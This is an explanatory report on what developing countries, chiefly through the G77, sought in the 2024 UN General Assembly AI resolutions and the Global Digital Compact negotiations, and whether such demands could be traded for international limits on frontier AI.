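# What developing countries have asked for in UN resolutions on AI and the Global Digital Compact, and whether it could be traded for limits on frontier AI

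## Who speaks for developing countries at the UN, and what force do these texts have?

Artificial intelligence (AI) became a regular subject of negotiation at the United Nations in 2023. Since then the General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, has adopted four main texts on civilian AI. The United States drafted the first, a resolution adopted in March 2024, and China drafted the second, adopted that July. The Global Digital Compact (the Compact), a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation, followed in September 2024. A resolution in August 2025 created a scientific panel and a recurring meeting of governments on AI. Developing countries helped negotiate all four texts, mostly through one bloc, the Group of 77 and China (G77). They asked for skills, money, technology and a say in the rules.

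Very few countries have much of the processing power, or compute, needed to train and run AI systems. The companies that train the most capable systems are chiefly in the United States and China, the two main frontier AI states. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) notes that researchers and technology executives now disagree in public over whether development of these systems should slow. Frontier limits, meaning internationally agreed restrictions on training or deploying the most capable systems, would fall on a handful of governments and need acceptance from many more. Developing countries have votes and want access to AI, so one possible trade is their support for frontier limits in exchange for access. Whether that could work depends in part on who can speak for developing countries and what a UN text obliges anyone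 to do.

### The Group of 77 and China

Seventy-seven developing countries founded the Group of 77 (G77) on 15 June 1964, at the end of the first UN Conference on Trade and Development in Geneva. The Group now has 134 members but has kept its name for its historical significance. The Cuban newspaper Escambray reported the same figure in September 2026 in *Grupo de los 77 más China deciden posturas en Nueva York*, an article on the annual meeting of the Group's foreign ministers.

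The Group's 134 members include Palestine, which has no vote in the Assembly, and China, which does not regard itself as a member. Mexico, a founder, left after it joined the OECD, the club of richer economies, in 1994. It won approval to return in 2023, but the Group's website does not yet list it. Without Palestine and China, the bloc has 132 votes, three more than two thirds of the Assembly. If it holds together, it can carry even resolutions for which the UN Charter requires a two-thirds majority.

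The Group lists China as a member. China gives the Group money and political support but calls itself a partner, which is why every joint statement is issued in the name of "the Group of 77 and China". A foreign ministry spokesperson used the phrase "closest cooperation partner" in June 2024, according to Xinhua's *China firmly stands with G77 in safeguarding int'l fairness, justice* (2024). China's status is a formality for most subjects on the UN's agenda, but it matters on AI because one of the two main frontier AI states puts its name to the bloc's demands, and the Group would struggle to table anything that Beijing saw as against its interests.

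A chair speaks for the Group and coordinates its positions. The post rotates every year among Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean, so the lead on a technical subject has passed through four diplomatic missions in four years: Cuba's in 2023, Uganda's in 2024, Iraq's in 2025 and Uruguay's in 2026. Uganda held the chair when the Compact talks closed, Iraq when states negotiated the scientific panel, and Uruguay when the first meeting on AI governance took place. RNA News' *Rwanda elected Chairperson of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) reported that ministers have elected Rwanda for 2027.

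The chair can say only what no important part of the membership will disown, and members range from Singapore and the United Arab Emirates to Haiti and Somalia. Joint positions are therefore general. On his blog, Javier Surasky reviewed seven declarations by the Group's foreign ministers and two summit documents from 2016 to 2024. He found the positions too vague to act on, which he blamed on the members' differences and the Group's weak institutions. He also found almost no explicit references to AI. Members disagreed about how far non-governmental bodies should take part in digital governance and how digital governance relates to human rights.

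That is one analyst's reading, and AI has since moved up the agenda, but the group's requests are still vague. Speaking for the Group of 77 (2026) at the first UN meeting on AI governance in July 2026, Uruguay's delegation named four areas for action, including financing, but gave no sum, deadline or donor. General language keeps the group's 134 states together, but it makes a poor opening bid because the other side cannot tell what would satisfy the group.

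Smaller groups usually endorse the G77's statement and then add their own. The African Group has 54 members. The least developed countries are a UN category of just over forty states with low incomes and fragile economies. The small island states, about forty of them, work through the Alliance of Small Island States. Memberships overlap heavily. Haiti, for example, belongs to the G77, the least developed countries and the island alliance. Small groups can take more specific positions, and occasionally a state values this more than the backing of a larger group. Palau left the G77 in 2004 because it judged that the island alliance served its environmental interests better.

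### How to read a resolution

A UN resolution is a single long sentence. Its subject is "The General Assembly", and the verbs that follow do all the work.

A UN resolution begins with a preamble of unnumbered clauses, which open with words such as "Recalling" or "Noting" and give reasons and precedents. Resolution 79/325 on the scientific panel, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), begins by recalling resolution 79/1 of 22 September 2024, which has the Compact as an annex. Numbered operative paragraphs follow the preamble and state what is to happen. Paragraph 6 of resolution 79/325, reprinted in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, opens with "Also decides" and schedules meetings on AI governance in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. A demand in an operative paragraph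 is at least addressed to someone, whereas one in the preamble is only mentioned.

By convention the operative verbs differ in force:

- "Decides" is for what the Assembly itself controls, such as creating a body or calling a meeting.
- "Requests" usually goes to the Secretary-General, whose staff then have to write the report or organise the event.
- "Calls upon" goes mostly to governments, which can ignore it at some political cost.
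- "Encourages" is weaker again, and a government that does nothing has little to explain.

Qualifiers weaken the texts further. "As appropriate" lets each state judge what is appropriate, and "voluntary" lets each state decide whether to contribute money. Provisions on technology transfer nearly always add "on mutually agreed terms", which means the owner transfers a technology only if it agrees to the conditions.

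None of these verbs legally obliges a government to regulate AI, share it or pay for it. Under the UN Charter, the Assembly can make recommendations to members but can bind them only on the organisation's internal business, such as the budget. The Compact has no greater force, since it is an annex to a resolution. A treaty is binding, but only on the states that ratify it. These limits reduce the value of the G77's majority, because the bloc could outvote the United States on every AI resolution without changing how AI is trained in American data centres.

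The texts still have practical effects. Once all states have accepted a phrase, it is hard to keep out of the next negotiation, so diplomats argue at length over single words. When the Assembly "decides" to create a body, that body is set up, with staff and meetings.

### How states adopt a text

One or more states submit a draft, and others may add their names as co-sponsors. A long list of co-sponsors is good evidence of broad support but not of authorship, because a government can co-sponsor a text it did not help write.

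For larger negotiations, the President of the General Assembly appoints two ambassadors to run the talks and issue numbered revisions of the draft. Talks on resolution 79/325 began in January 2025, and the third revision appeared on 24 June, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). That revision added an explicit statement that the text covers only non-military AI. Successive drafts show outsiders which demands were included and at what stage any were dropped.

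When the ambassadors think a draft is close enough to agreement, they often use the silence procedure. They circulate the text with a deadline, commonly two or three days away, and if no state objects in time, the draft counts as agreed. An objection "breaks silence" and reopens talks. The procedure puts the burden on objectors, who must come forward and take responsibility for the delay. It is hardest on large groups, whose chair must consult dozens of capitals before the deadline. It also lets even a single government stop a text that everyone else is ready to accept, at least until the organisers decide to go ahead without it.

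Formal adoption happens later, in the Assembly hall, and most often without a vote. Any member can request a vote, so adoption without one means only that nobody did. The UN General Assembly's catalogue records that states adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025. At the same meeting, the United States called for a recorded vote on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a grouping of former Soviet republics. The United Nations' press summary, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, gives the result as 114 in favour, 1 against and 19 abstentions. A recorded vote shows each state's position, but when a text is adopted by consensus, readers have to look for reservations in the speeches around it.

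In one such speech on 26 August, Iraq, speaking for the G77, urged all delegations to support the AI resolution but warned that the Group's "considerable flexibility" in the talks did not mean it had compromised on its core priorities, notably capacity-building. In other words, the bloc had accepted less than it wanted and intended to seek the rest later.

### Demands, agreed texts and sponsors' drafts

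Three kinds of document are quoted as evidence of what developing countries want, but each shows something different. Statements by those countries, alone or through a group, show their demands. A text the Assembly has adopted shows what all states could accept. A sponsoring power's draft shows what that power chose to promote, even if a hundred developing countries later co-sponsored it.

Capacity-building, the term that recurs most, means help to acquire the skills, institutions and infrastructure needed to build, use and regulate AI. In July 2026 the Group of 77 wanted it to "move beyond isolated training activities", strengthen universities, research centres and regulators, and include technology transfer and fair access to data. The Group wanted the ability to shape AI as well as use it, and it described the AI divide, the gap between and within countries in the ability to build, use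 and govern AI, in the same terms.

Resolution 79/325 also deals with capacity, but only as a topic for discussion. Paragraph 4(b), which the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* website quotes among the themes for debate, covers capacity gaps, access to AI applications and skills in high-performance computing. It doesn't commit anyone to supplying computers. The July 2024 resolution has capacity-building in its title, but China drafted it and chose the subject. All three texts mention capacity, and only the G77 statement is direct evidence of a demand from developing countries.

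Statements and drafts from before an agreement are a better guide to what developing countries hoped for than later ones, because once states have agreed a formula, the side that wanted more tends to repeat it. In its July 2026 statement, for example, the G77 asked for "innovative voluntary financing options", although "voluntary" is a word that donors favour. The same phrase appears in the title of a report by the Secretary-General that the Group cited.

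Some UN documents carry less authority than their letterhead suggests. After the July meeting, its two chairs published an 18-page summary. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a page from the UN's digital technology office, lists the four areas of "emerging convergence" they observed. States did not negotiate the summary, so it reflects only the chairs' interpretation of the meeting. UN publicity has even less authority, though it can contain useful facts. EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release, describes more than 1,500 written submissions in which governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Those governments include rich ones, so the ranking cannot be taken as the view of developing countries.

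### From the 2023 consultations to New York in 2027

Three UN bodies recur in this history. The High-level Advisory Body on AI was a temporary group of 39 experts whom the Secretary-General appointed to recommend how the world should govern AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) consists of 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity, who assess the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue) is the recurring UN meeting where all governments discuss how to govern AI, with companies, researchers and civil society attending.

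| Date | Event | G77 chair |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | Governments and others hold consultations on a future Global Digital Compact | Cuba |
| 26 October 2023 | The Secretary-General launches the High-level Advisory Body | Cuba |
| 21 March 2024 | The Assembly adopts the US-drafted resolution on AI, 78/265 | Uganda |
| 1 July 2024 | The Assembly adopts the Chinese-drafted resolution on AI capacity-building, 78/311 | Uganda |
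| 22 September 2024 | The Assembly adopts the Pact for the Future, with the Compact as an annex | Uganda |
| 26 August 2025 | The Assembly creates the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue in resolution 79/325 | Iraq |
| 6–7 July 2026 | The first Global Dialogue meets in Geneva, about a week after the Panel's preliminary report | Uruguay |
| 3–4 May 2027 | The second Global Dialogue is due to meet in New York | Rwanda |

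The Dialogue had a ceremonial launch in New York on 25 September 2025 (Digital Watch, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched*, 2025), but its first working session was in Geneva.

The New York meeting has a harder task. Its chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea, must hold talks among governments to agree "common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The result feeds into a high-level review of the Compact in September 2027. The first pair of chairs reported that states still differ on the scope, priorities and institutional form of AI governance. Paragraph 6 of resolution 79/325 lists no meeting after New York, so governments are likely to discuss the Dialogue's future there too.

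## What do the two General Assembly resolutions of 2024 promise developing countries?

In two resolutions in 2024, the General Assembly asked governments to help developing countries with skills, money and technology for AI. Neither resolution names a sum, a donor or a deadline for governments, and neither limits what any AI developer may build. The Assembly adopted the US-led resolution (78/265, 21 March) and the China-led one (78/311, 1 July) without a vote, and the United States and China each co-sponsored the other's resolution.

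The US-led resolution uses stronger verbs than China's on both money and technology transfer, and is the only one of the two to mention compute, even though China's has "capacity-building" in its title.

Both resolutions leave out military AI. The preamble of 78/265 limits that resolution to systems "in the non-military domain", and the preamble of 78/311 has a similar disclaimer.

### The US-led resolution

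In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order under which the United States was to lead efforts towards an international framework for AI. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024), a note from the American Society of International Law, presents resolution 78/265 as a result of that order. According to the UN General Assembly's verbatim record, Ambassador Linda Thomas-Greenfield said on the day of adoption that American diplomats had consulted more than 120 countries over several months.

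The United States submitted its draft on 11 March with 54 co-sponsors. About twenty of them belonged to the G77, including Brazil, Kenya, South Africa and Morocco. Morocco's ambassador, Omar Hilale, called AI's potential to speed up human development "huge" but warned of malicious use (Africanews, 2024). By 21 March the list of co-sponsors had grown to 123 countries, including China, India and roughly half of the G77's members, but not Uganda, which chaired the Group that year.

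In operative paragraph 1 of its March resolution, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), the UN General Assembly "resolves to bridge" the AI divide, but it does not assign the work to anyone. Paragraph 2 adds that the standard of safe, secure and trustworthy AI should "promote, not hinder" equitable access to the benefits, particularly for developing countries. Both quotations come from the draft, but the record of the meeting shows no amendment, so this is the wording that passed. The United States helped to write the paragraph 2 clause, which has had little attention. It matters for any talks on frontier limits because a government could quote it against a safety rule that it believed would keep AI from its people.

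The help for developing countries is in paragraph 4. The Assembly "calls upon" governments, and "invites" companies and others, to assist developing countries in seven ways:

- 4(a): widen their part in developing and using AI, through capacity-building, digital literacy and technology transfer on mutually agreed terms.
- 4(b): improve their digital connections and their access to new technology, through partnerships.
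- 4(c): help them, and the least developed countries above all, past structural obstacles, with affordable technology and more research.
- 4(d): aim to increase funding for research and innovation that serves the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030.
- 4(e): enable "international innovation-based environments" in which they can build expertise, harness data and compute, and develop their own rules.
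- 4(f): urgently mobilise technology transfer, capacity-building, technical assistance and financing, in accordance with their own needs, policies and priorities.
- 4(g): promote access to AI, and its design and use, for sustainable development.

The words "including by" introduce the list, so governments can choose among its items. A government that pays for a digital literacy course has acted on 4(a) and can ignore the other six items.

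Paragraph 4(f) comes closest to what developing countries usually ask for. It explicitly mentions financing, is the only item marked as urgent, and lets the countries receiving help choose the priorities. It also uses the phrase "means of implementation", the UN's term for the money, technology and skills needed to carry out a promise, which developing countries have long pressed for in development talks. But it specifies no amount and does not require any group of countries to pay.

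Under the compute clause, 4(e), governments are to enable environments that improve developing countries' abilities, including the ability to "harness data and compute resources". This is weaker than it looks, because a country that rents processing time from an American cloud company is already harnessing compute. Nothing in the clause implies that anyone will supply chips, build a data centre or sell capacity at a lower price.

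The phrase "mutually agreed terms" already lets the owner of a technology refuse to transfer it. As an extra precaution, Thomas-Greenfield said in her speech that the United States understood the phrase "to mean a voluntary basis". That reading leaves no room to argue later that governments should press their companies to agree.

#### The safety clauses

Paragraph 5 is the closest either resolution comes to a prohibition. The Assembly calls on states and, where applicable, others to refrain from using or stop using AI systems that cannot comply with international human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. The paragraph covers the use of AI systems but not their training, and each government decides for itself which systems fall under it.

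Paragraph 6 covers safety more broadly but uses a weaker verb. The Assembly "encourages" states to promote safe AI in seventeen ways, "where appropriate" and in line with their national priorities and circumstances. Clause 6(b) is the closest to today's debate on frontier AI. It concerns evaluating and testing systems, and reducing their risks, during design and before deployment. But it begins with "encouraging effective measures", so the Assembly is encouraging states to encourage others to act. The clause does not specify which systems need testing, who should test them or what should happen when a system fails, all of which an agreement on frontier limits would have to settle.

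Other items cover the reporting of incidents by users and third parties (6(c)), risk monitoring and impact assessments (6(e)), and the security of AI systems, including physical security (6(f)). Only 6(n) mentions "advanced" AI systems. It calls for those who build and run AI to share more information on benefits and risks, again on mutually agreed terms. A company can therefore decline to share its safety findings, as it can its technology.

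The help in paragraph 4 of the resolution does not depend on the safety measures in paragraph 6. A developing country that ignores the safety measures has the same claim to assistance as one that follows them, and a frontier AI state that gives no assistance faces no extra safety duties. According to the American Society of International Law's note, the resolution creates no rules, starts no work on a treaty and proposes no form of international governance for AI.

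#### What states said on 21 March

The Assembly reached the draft near the end of a meeting mainly about racial discrimination. Only the United States spoke on the draft before adoption, and the G77 made no statement on it. Afterwards Mexico, which had not co-sponsored the draft, asked to explain its position. The President refused because the Assembly had moved on to the next item and he had been advised that Mexico's request came too late. Mexico's delegate replied that she had asked during the right item, but she never got to make her statement.

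Developing countries also spoke about technology that morning, during the debate on racism. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good* reports that Uganda, on behalf of the African Group, raised debt relief, poverty and the transfer of technology, "including digital technologies", in a speech on reparations for slavery and colonialism. Haiti, for the Caribbean Community, listed technology transfer and finance among the fields in which discrimination holds back vulnerable countries. Both speakers treated access to technology as a matter of historical justice. In the resolution, such access is a means to meet development targets, which is easier for donors to accept because it doesn't imply that they owe anything.

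### The China-led resolution

China's leader, Xi Jinping, had launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, the same month as Biden's order. China's diplomats then held four rounds of consultations with member states on a resolution, as well as bilateral exchanges, according to a report by the state news agency Xinhua in China Daily (2024). The report also describes "over 140 countries saying yes", but this is the number of co-sponsors, as the Assembly took no vote.

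The draft that the UN General Assembly received on 25 June had 28 sponsors, all of which except Kazakhstan appear on the G77's membership list. Fifteen of them had not sponsored the US-led text in March, including Uganda, Iraq, Cuba, Iran, Syria and Venezuela. Four African states, Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia, were early sponsors of both texts. Zambia later organised a high-level meeting on AI capacity-building with China (Mohammed, in *Deputy Secretary-General's message to the High-Level Meeting on International Cooperation*).

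Razdan reported in the South China Morning Post that more than 140 countries, including the United States, had signed on by the time the General Assembly adopted the resolution six days later.

The adopted text, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), is shorter than the American resolution and deals mainly with help for developing countries. Its 15 operative paragraphs cover money, technology and institutions.

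In paragraph 2 the Assembly encourages governments to put AI into their national development plans and make "necessary investments", which puts part of the cost on developing countries themselves. It also encourages the international community to increase financing and technical assistance, including through voluntary initiatives. In the preamble the Assembly stresses the importance of "adequate public and private financing", but no operative paragraph includes the word "adequate".

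**Infrastructure and obstacles.** In paragraph 4, the Assembly uses a stronger verb, calling upon states to strengthen partnerships that "lift obstacles", partly by widening access to infrastructure, knowledge and skills. The stated aim is digital connectivity, so the infrastructure seems to be mainly networks.

**Technology and training.** Paragraph 5 of China's resolution is the most concrete. It encourages states to cooperate more on technology transfer (on mutually agreed terms), technical assistance, lifelong learning, joint research and staff training. It also mentions "voluntary" joint international laboratories and AI capacity-building centres. The American text asks all states alike for help, while this paragraph asks in particular developed countries and "those developing countries in a position to do so". That last phrase covers China without naming it. Donors often want such wording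 because it spreads the burden, and China accepted it in its own draft.

**Business.** In paragraph 6 the Assembly calls upon the international community to provide a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI.

**The United Nations.** In paragraph 12 the Assembly supports a "central and coordinating role" for the UN in "international development cooperation", rather than in AI governance. In paragraph 13 it asks UN bodies for more action-oriented work on AI capacity, including through voluntary and transparent frameworks, and for the meaningful participation of developing countries in AI processes. Under paragraph 9, UN agencies are to do their share within their existing mandates and resources, so without new money from the regular budget.

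The China-led text has no clause like the American one on evaluation before deployment. It also doesn't ask states to stop using systems that threaten human rights, although paragraphs 2 and 3 require respect for human rights in general terms. Its safety language is mostly in the preamble, apart from a request in paragraph 7 to weigh benefits and risks and to counter racism and other algorithmic bias. The most ambitious idea, that states should enjoy "equal opportunities" in designing, developing and using AI, is also in the preamble, next to a reference to intellectual property rights.

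China's ambassador, Fu Cong, introduced the draft by saying that most people, especially in developing countries, had yet to gain real access to AI or benefit from it, according to China Daily's *Resolution aims to bolster global efforts, advocates equitable access to benefits* (2024). The UN press summary of the meeting, *Worried about Increasing Extreme Violence Worldwide*, reports no other speech on the text, but it is not an official record and may be incomplete.

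### The same demands in both texts

The table sets out eight demands with the verb and the main qualifier that each text attaches to them.

| Demand | 78/265 (US-led) | 78/311 (China-led) |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 4(f): "calls upon" states to mobilise it urgently, in accordance with national needs. 4(d): "aiming to increase" research funding | 2: "encourages" an increase, including through voluntary initiatives |
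| Technology transfer | 4(a), 4(f): "calls upon", on mutually agreed terms | 5: "encourages", on mutually agreed terms |
| Compute | 4(e): "calls upon" states to enable environments in which countries can harness it | Not named. 4: "calls upon" states to widen access to infrastructure |
| Open source | 6(o): "encourages" research on its benefits and risks, where appropriate | 7: "encourages" states to consider benefits and risks when scaling it up |
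| Languages | 6(m): "encourages" systems that preserve linguistic diversity, where appropriate | 7: "encourages", in nearly the same words |
| Non-discriminatory business environment | 9: "recognizes the need for" collaboration to provide it | 6: "calls upon" the international community to provide it |
| Voice in governance | 8, 13: "acknowledges" the need for participation and the UN's part in it | 13: "calls upon" the UN system to support cooperation that promotes participation |
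| Role of the UN | 13: "acknowledges" its unique contribution to consensus on safe AI | 12: "supports" its central role in development cooperation |

On finance and technology transfer, the US-led resolution of March uses a stronger verb ("calls upon") than the Chinese-led resolution 78/311 of July ("encourages"). The difference is smaller than it appears, because paragraph 4 of the US-led text offers a list of options, while paragraph 5 of the Chinese-led text at least singles out developed countries. Still, 78/311 did not give developing countries firmer promises than donors had already accepted in March.

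The word "compute" appears once in 78/265 and nowhere in 78/311. The United States had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, which made the subject awkward for both governments. That may be why China left the word out, but this is a guess. Developing countries kept the earlier language, because the preamble of 78/311 reaffirms 78/265, but they lost a chance to improve on it in the one resolution wholly about their capacity.

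The business clause, by contrast, is the clearest case of wording that grew stronger from the first resolution to the second. The phrase "non-discriminatory business environment" was already in paragraph 9 of the American text, almost word for word, though press accounts of 78/311 gave it a prominent place and Razdan's report, which called the adoption a diplomatic win for Beijing, opened with it. In March the Assembly recognised a need for the public and private sectors to work together on such an environment. In July, in China's resolution, it called upon the international community to provide one. The clause concerns trade conditions that matter to China at least as much as to most developing countries.

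The second resolution, 78/311, goes slightly further than the first on open source. The first presents it as a subject for study, while the second includes a request that states consider the risks as they use more of it, which implies that they will. Its preamble also credits open-source software, open models and open data with spreading the benefits of AI. For countries that cannot train large models themselves, models that anyone may download are easier to obtain than closed ones through technology transfer, because they need no separate agreement with the owner. Open models would also complicate limits on frontier AI, since a developer cannot take back a model once others have copied it.

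The verbs are a rough measure of what the resolutions promise, since a well-funded programme under "encourages" would be worth more to a ministry in Lusaka or Dhaka than a "calls upon" that produces nothing. But they show where negotiators met resistance, and on money and technology the resistance evidently came from other governments as well as the United States.

### Did China's draft start with language on sanctions?

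The draft of 25 June and the adopted text of 78/311 have the same wording. If negotiators softened anything, they did so before China tabled the draft.

One line in the preamble looks like the result of such softening. In it, the Assembly expresses unease that "actions inconsistent with international law" and with the UN Charter may hold back AI's development and global cooperation, but it gives no example of such an action. The G77 and states under sanctions normally call sanctions that the Security Council has not authorised "unilateral coercive measures". Neither resolution contains that term or mentions export controls.

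However, the sentence in 78/311 resembles an older one in the 2030 Agenda, the UN development plan that both resolutions reaffirm. The Agenda urges states not to apply unilateral economic, financial or trade measures that are contrary to international law and the Charter and that impede development. Resolution 78/311 uses the vaguer word "actions" instead of naming economic measures.

The circumstances also make it clear that Fu had American restrictions in mind. Cuba, Iran, Syria and Venezuela, all under American sanctions at the time, were among the first sponsors. On the day of adoption, Fu thanked the United States for its positive role in the talks but strongly criticised a rule that the US Treasury had proposed ten days earlier to restrict and monitor American investment in Chinese AI, as Fortune (2024) reported.

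This makes it plausible, but does not prove, that the line replaced a more pointed one. China may have chosen the vague version from the start because it wanted the United States as a co-sponsor. Only a draft from before 25 June could settle the question. Either way, the United States could co-sponsor a text expressing concern about unlawful actions because it regards its own sanctions and export controls as lawful, while China and Cuba could tell their own audiences that the line referred to the United States.

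### Did developing countries shape these texts, or did two rivals compete for their support?

Some evidence suggests that developing countries put their own demands into the resolutions. Much of the wording about money and technology comes from decades of development negotiations in which the G77 took part. Thomas-Greenfield acknowledged edits from a "diverse collection of negotiators". Her remark on voluntary technology transfer also suggests this, since a government has little reason to narrow a phrase in its own draft unless others wanted it there or might read more into it. About half of the G77 also chose to sign the American text.

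However, sponsoring or welcoming a resolution is weak evidence of having written it. The South Centre, a policy institute that developing countries run in Geneva, took up the second resolution within weeks. *The United Nations Call to Enhance International Cooperation for Capacity-Building* (Correa, 2024) described the resolution's purpose as cooperation on capacity and AI development that is ethical, equitable and beneficial to all. This suggests that developing countries were interested in what China had drafted, but it does not show which of them asked for what.

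The case for competition between the United States and China rests on who wrote the texts, when, and what each added. Both governments had announced plans to lead on AI governance in October 2023. Thomas-Greenfield told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Medicine Hat News (2024), that the American aim was international consensus on "a shared approach" to designing and using AI. The American draft has a full paragraph on human rights, seventeen safety measures and a passage on trusted data flows across borders, all American priorities. China's text, three months later, dropped most of this, kept the development chapter, strengthened the clause on business conditions and added the line on unlawful actions. If the G77 had been the main author of either text, it would probably include the group's usual language on unilateral measures and some form of obligation on developed countries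 to pay.

Although the two governments were competing, they weren't trying to defeat each other's texts. Each co-sponsored both resolutions, which in turn offered developing countries more or less the same things. Fu described the American resolution as "more general" and his own as focused on capacity-building, but much of the second text copies the first, including the passages on language diversity and the definition of an AI system's life cycle.

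On balance, competition best explains why there were two resolutions and who chose their subjects, while the influence of developing countries shows in particular phrases, especially in 4(f). The resolutions are therefore poor evidence of what developing countries want most. They put language diversity, finance, open source and fair competition on one long list, with no indication of which a government would give up to get another. Anyone offering a package in exchange for support on frontier limits would need to know that.

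The two resolutions give some idea of what countries will accept in return for supporting a non-binding text. More than 120 countries co-sponsored the first, led by the United States, and more than 140 the second, led by China, in return for promises that required nothing of either power. The co-sponsors gave up nothing either, since neither text required them to restrict their own use of AI, back inspections or refuse business with a developer that broke a rule. Support for frontier limits could involve all three, so how easily the two powers gathered co-sponsors in 2024 is not a reliable guide to what countries would want in return for such support.

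### The study that developing countries were due to receive

Paragraph 15 of 78/311 is the only one in either resolution that sets a deadline. In it, the Assembly asks the Secretary-General to report at its eightieth session, which ran from September 2025 to September 2026, on the "unique challenges" that developing countries face in building AI capacity, with recommendations. That report could have estimated which countries need what, which neither resolution does.

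It is unclear whether the Secretary-General ever issued one. His July 2025 report, the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), appears to be a different document. The UN's catalogue lists it as a response to resolution 79/1, which contains the Compact, and it came out during the seventy-ninth session. Its subject is also narrower: ways to raise voluntary money.

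The wording of paragraph 15 may explain the uncertainty. The Secretary-General was to report "within existing resources, processes and documents". The Assembly gave him no extra staff or money for the study, and "documents" meant he could put his findings in a report on another subject.

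## What did developing countries ask for in the Global Digital Compact talks, and what survived?

The Global Digital Compact gave developing countries a UN meeting on AI that every government can attend and a scientific panel with members from all regions, but no money. The first two drafts included a $100 million fund for AI. The third draft removed the amount, and the fourth removed the fund.

The Compact talks are a better guide to what developing countries wanted than the two AI resolutions of 2024, because neither the United States nor China drafted the Compact. Two ambassadors at a time, the co-facilitators, wrote the text. Anna Karin Eneström of Sweden served throughout, with Claver Gatete of Rwanda in 2023 and Chola Milambo of Zambia in 2024. They produced a first version, the "zero draft", and then four revisions.

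The zero draft of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024) was published on 1 April, revision 1 on 15 May and revision 2 on 26 June. Revision 3, the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), is dated 11 July and went only to governments, but it leaked. The leaked copy is probably genuine, because the Internet Society's *Global Digital Compact Rev.3 Matrix* (2024), compiled four days later, quotes long passages that match it almost word for word. Revision 4 leaked too, and the fullest account of its wording is a comparison with revision 3 on Surasky's blog.

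### What the G77 wanted before there was a draft

The G77 set out its position on AI on 25 May 2023, when Cuba held the chair. In its *Statement of the Group of 77 and China* (2023), a Cuban diplomat proposed that the Compact consider an "enhanced international technology framework". The framework could give developing countries preferential access to advanced technologies, build their productive capacities and end "discriminatory restrictions", though he didn't say whose.

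The Group also thought the Compact could explore norms and regulatory standards on the use of AI to speed up sustainable development, with developing countries taking an effective part. The Group did not mention dangerous AI systems in the speech. The only estimate it gave, citing UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, was that AI could contribute $13–16 trillion to the world economy by 2030.

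The tone was sharper by 12 February 2024, when Uganda's deputy ambassador, speaking for the Group of 77, included "ending technological monopoly" in a long list of priorities. The list also included refraining from unilateral economic, financial or trade measures, and he later named unilateral coercive measures as one of the structural obstacles to developing new technology. He repeated the request for preferential access.

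The Group wanted all countries to take a "full and equal" part in any decisions about international AI governance, with the UN in the lead. It also wanted technology transfer "on favorable terms for developing countries", a much stronger demand than transfer on terms that both sides accept.

In the speech, the Group complained that the co-facilitators' paper summarising the 2023 discussions did not mention technology transfer from developed to developing countries, although the Group had raised it repeatedly. The Group also asked for more time between readings, because small delegations have to consult experts at home, and insisted that governments should lead the process rather than companies or civil society.

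The Group's two speeches were about access, terms and participation. It did not propose a fund for AI or mention compute in either speech, though the written proposals it sent in 2023 may have been more specific. The fund and the compute clauses came into the talks with the zero draft.

Individual countries also made demands that the G77, a bloc of 134, could not easily make. At consultations on 29 February, Bangladesh endorsed the G77's position and asked for the Compact to include the principle of "digital sovereignty", meaning each country's right to regulate its digital environment according to its own values and priorities. It also wanted a mechanism to compensate individuals fairly for the personal data from which others create wealth. Bangladesh asked for AI to be safe, trustworthy and explainable, so at least one of the least developed countries was raising safety at this stage, though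 mainly in connection with bias and discrimination.

Digital sovereignty did not become a principle, although the later drafts mention respect for national policies and priorities. None of the drafts from April to July include compensation for data. The closest is a request in revision 3 for a UN working group to consider "sharing the benefits of data".

### How governments received the zero draft

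On 1 April the co-facilitators sent governments the zero draft, with a covering letter reporting a positive response to the outline discussed in February and March (United Nations, 2024). They presented the draft in person on 5 April. Digital Watch's *(3rd meeting) Global Digital Compact* (2024), a machine-made transcript with some garbled passages, records what delegations said that day.

Uganda, again speaking for the G77, praised the zero draft for its measurable commitments and called its AI proposals "a good basis". It objected mainly to the conditions on technology transfer. The draft referred to "voluntary transfer of digital technologies on mutually agreed terms", and Uganda said such "excessive caveating" went beyond the 2030 Agenda and was unacceptable to the Group.

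The complaint was fair about "voluntary" but only partly fair about "mutually agreed". The 2030 Agenda's target on technology transfer, which concerns environmental technologies, also includes the phrase "as mutually agreed", but there it follows a promise of favourable terms, including concessional and preferential ones. The zero draft kept the requirement for mutual agreement but omitted the promise of favourable terms.

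Uganda also regretted that the draft paid little attention to obstacles such as unilateral coercive measures. China endorsed the G77 statement and asked for the section on principles to oppose such measures outright.

The United States welcomed the draft as serious and ambitious but wanted to avoid duplication and preferred to support existing UN bodies. It said any UN role in AI governance should rest on rigorous analysis and stay within existing mandates. It also asked for safeguards for intellectual property.

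The G77's position on new institutions was closer to the American one than its rhetoric suggested. It repeated that states should consider new bodies only if these filled a gap or reinforced what already existed, because they would cost money and the UN was short of it. One of the proposed bodies was a fund for AI.

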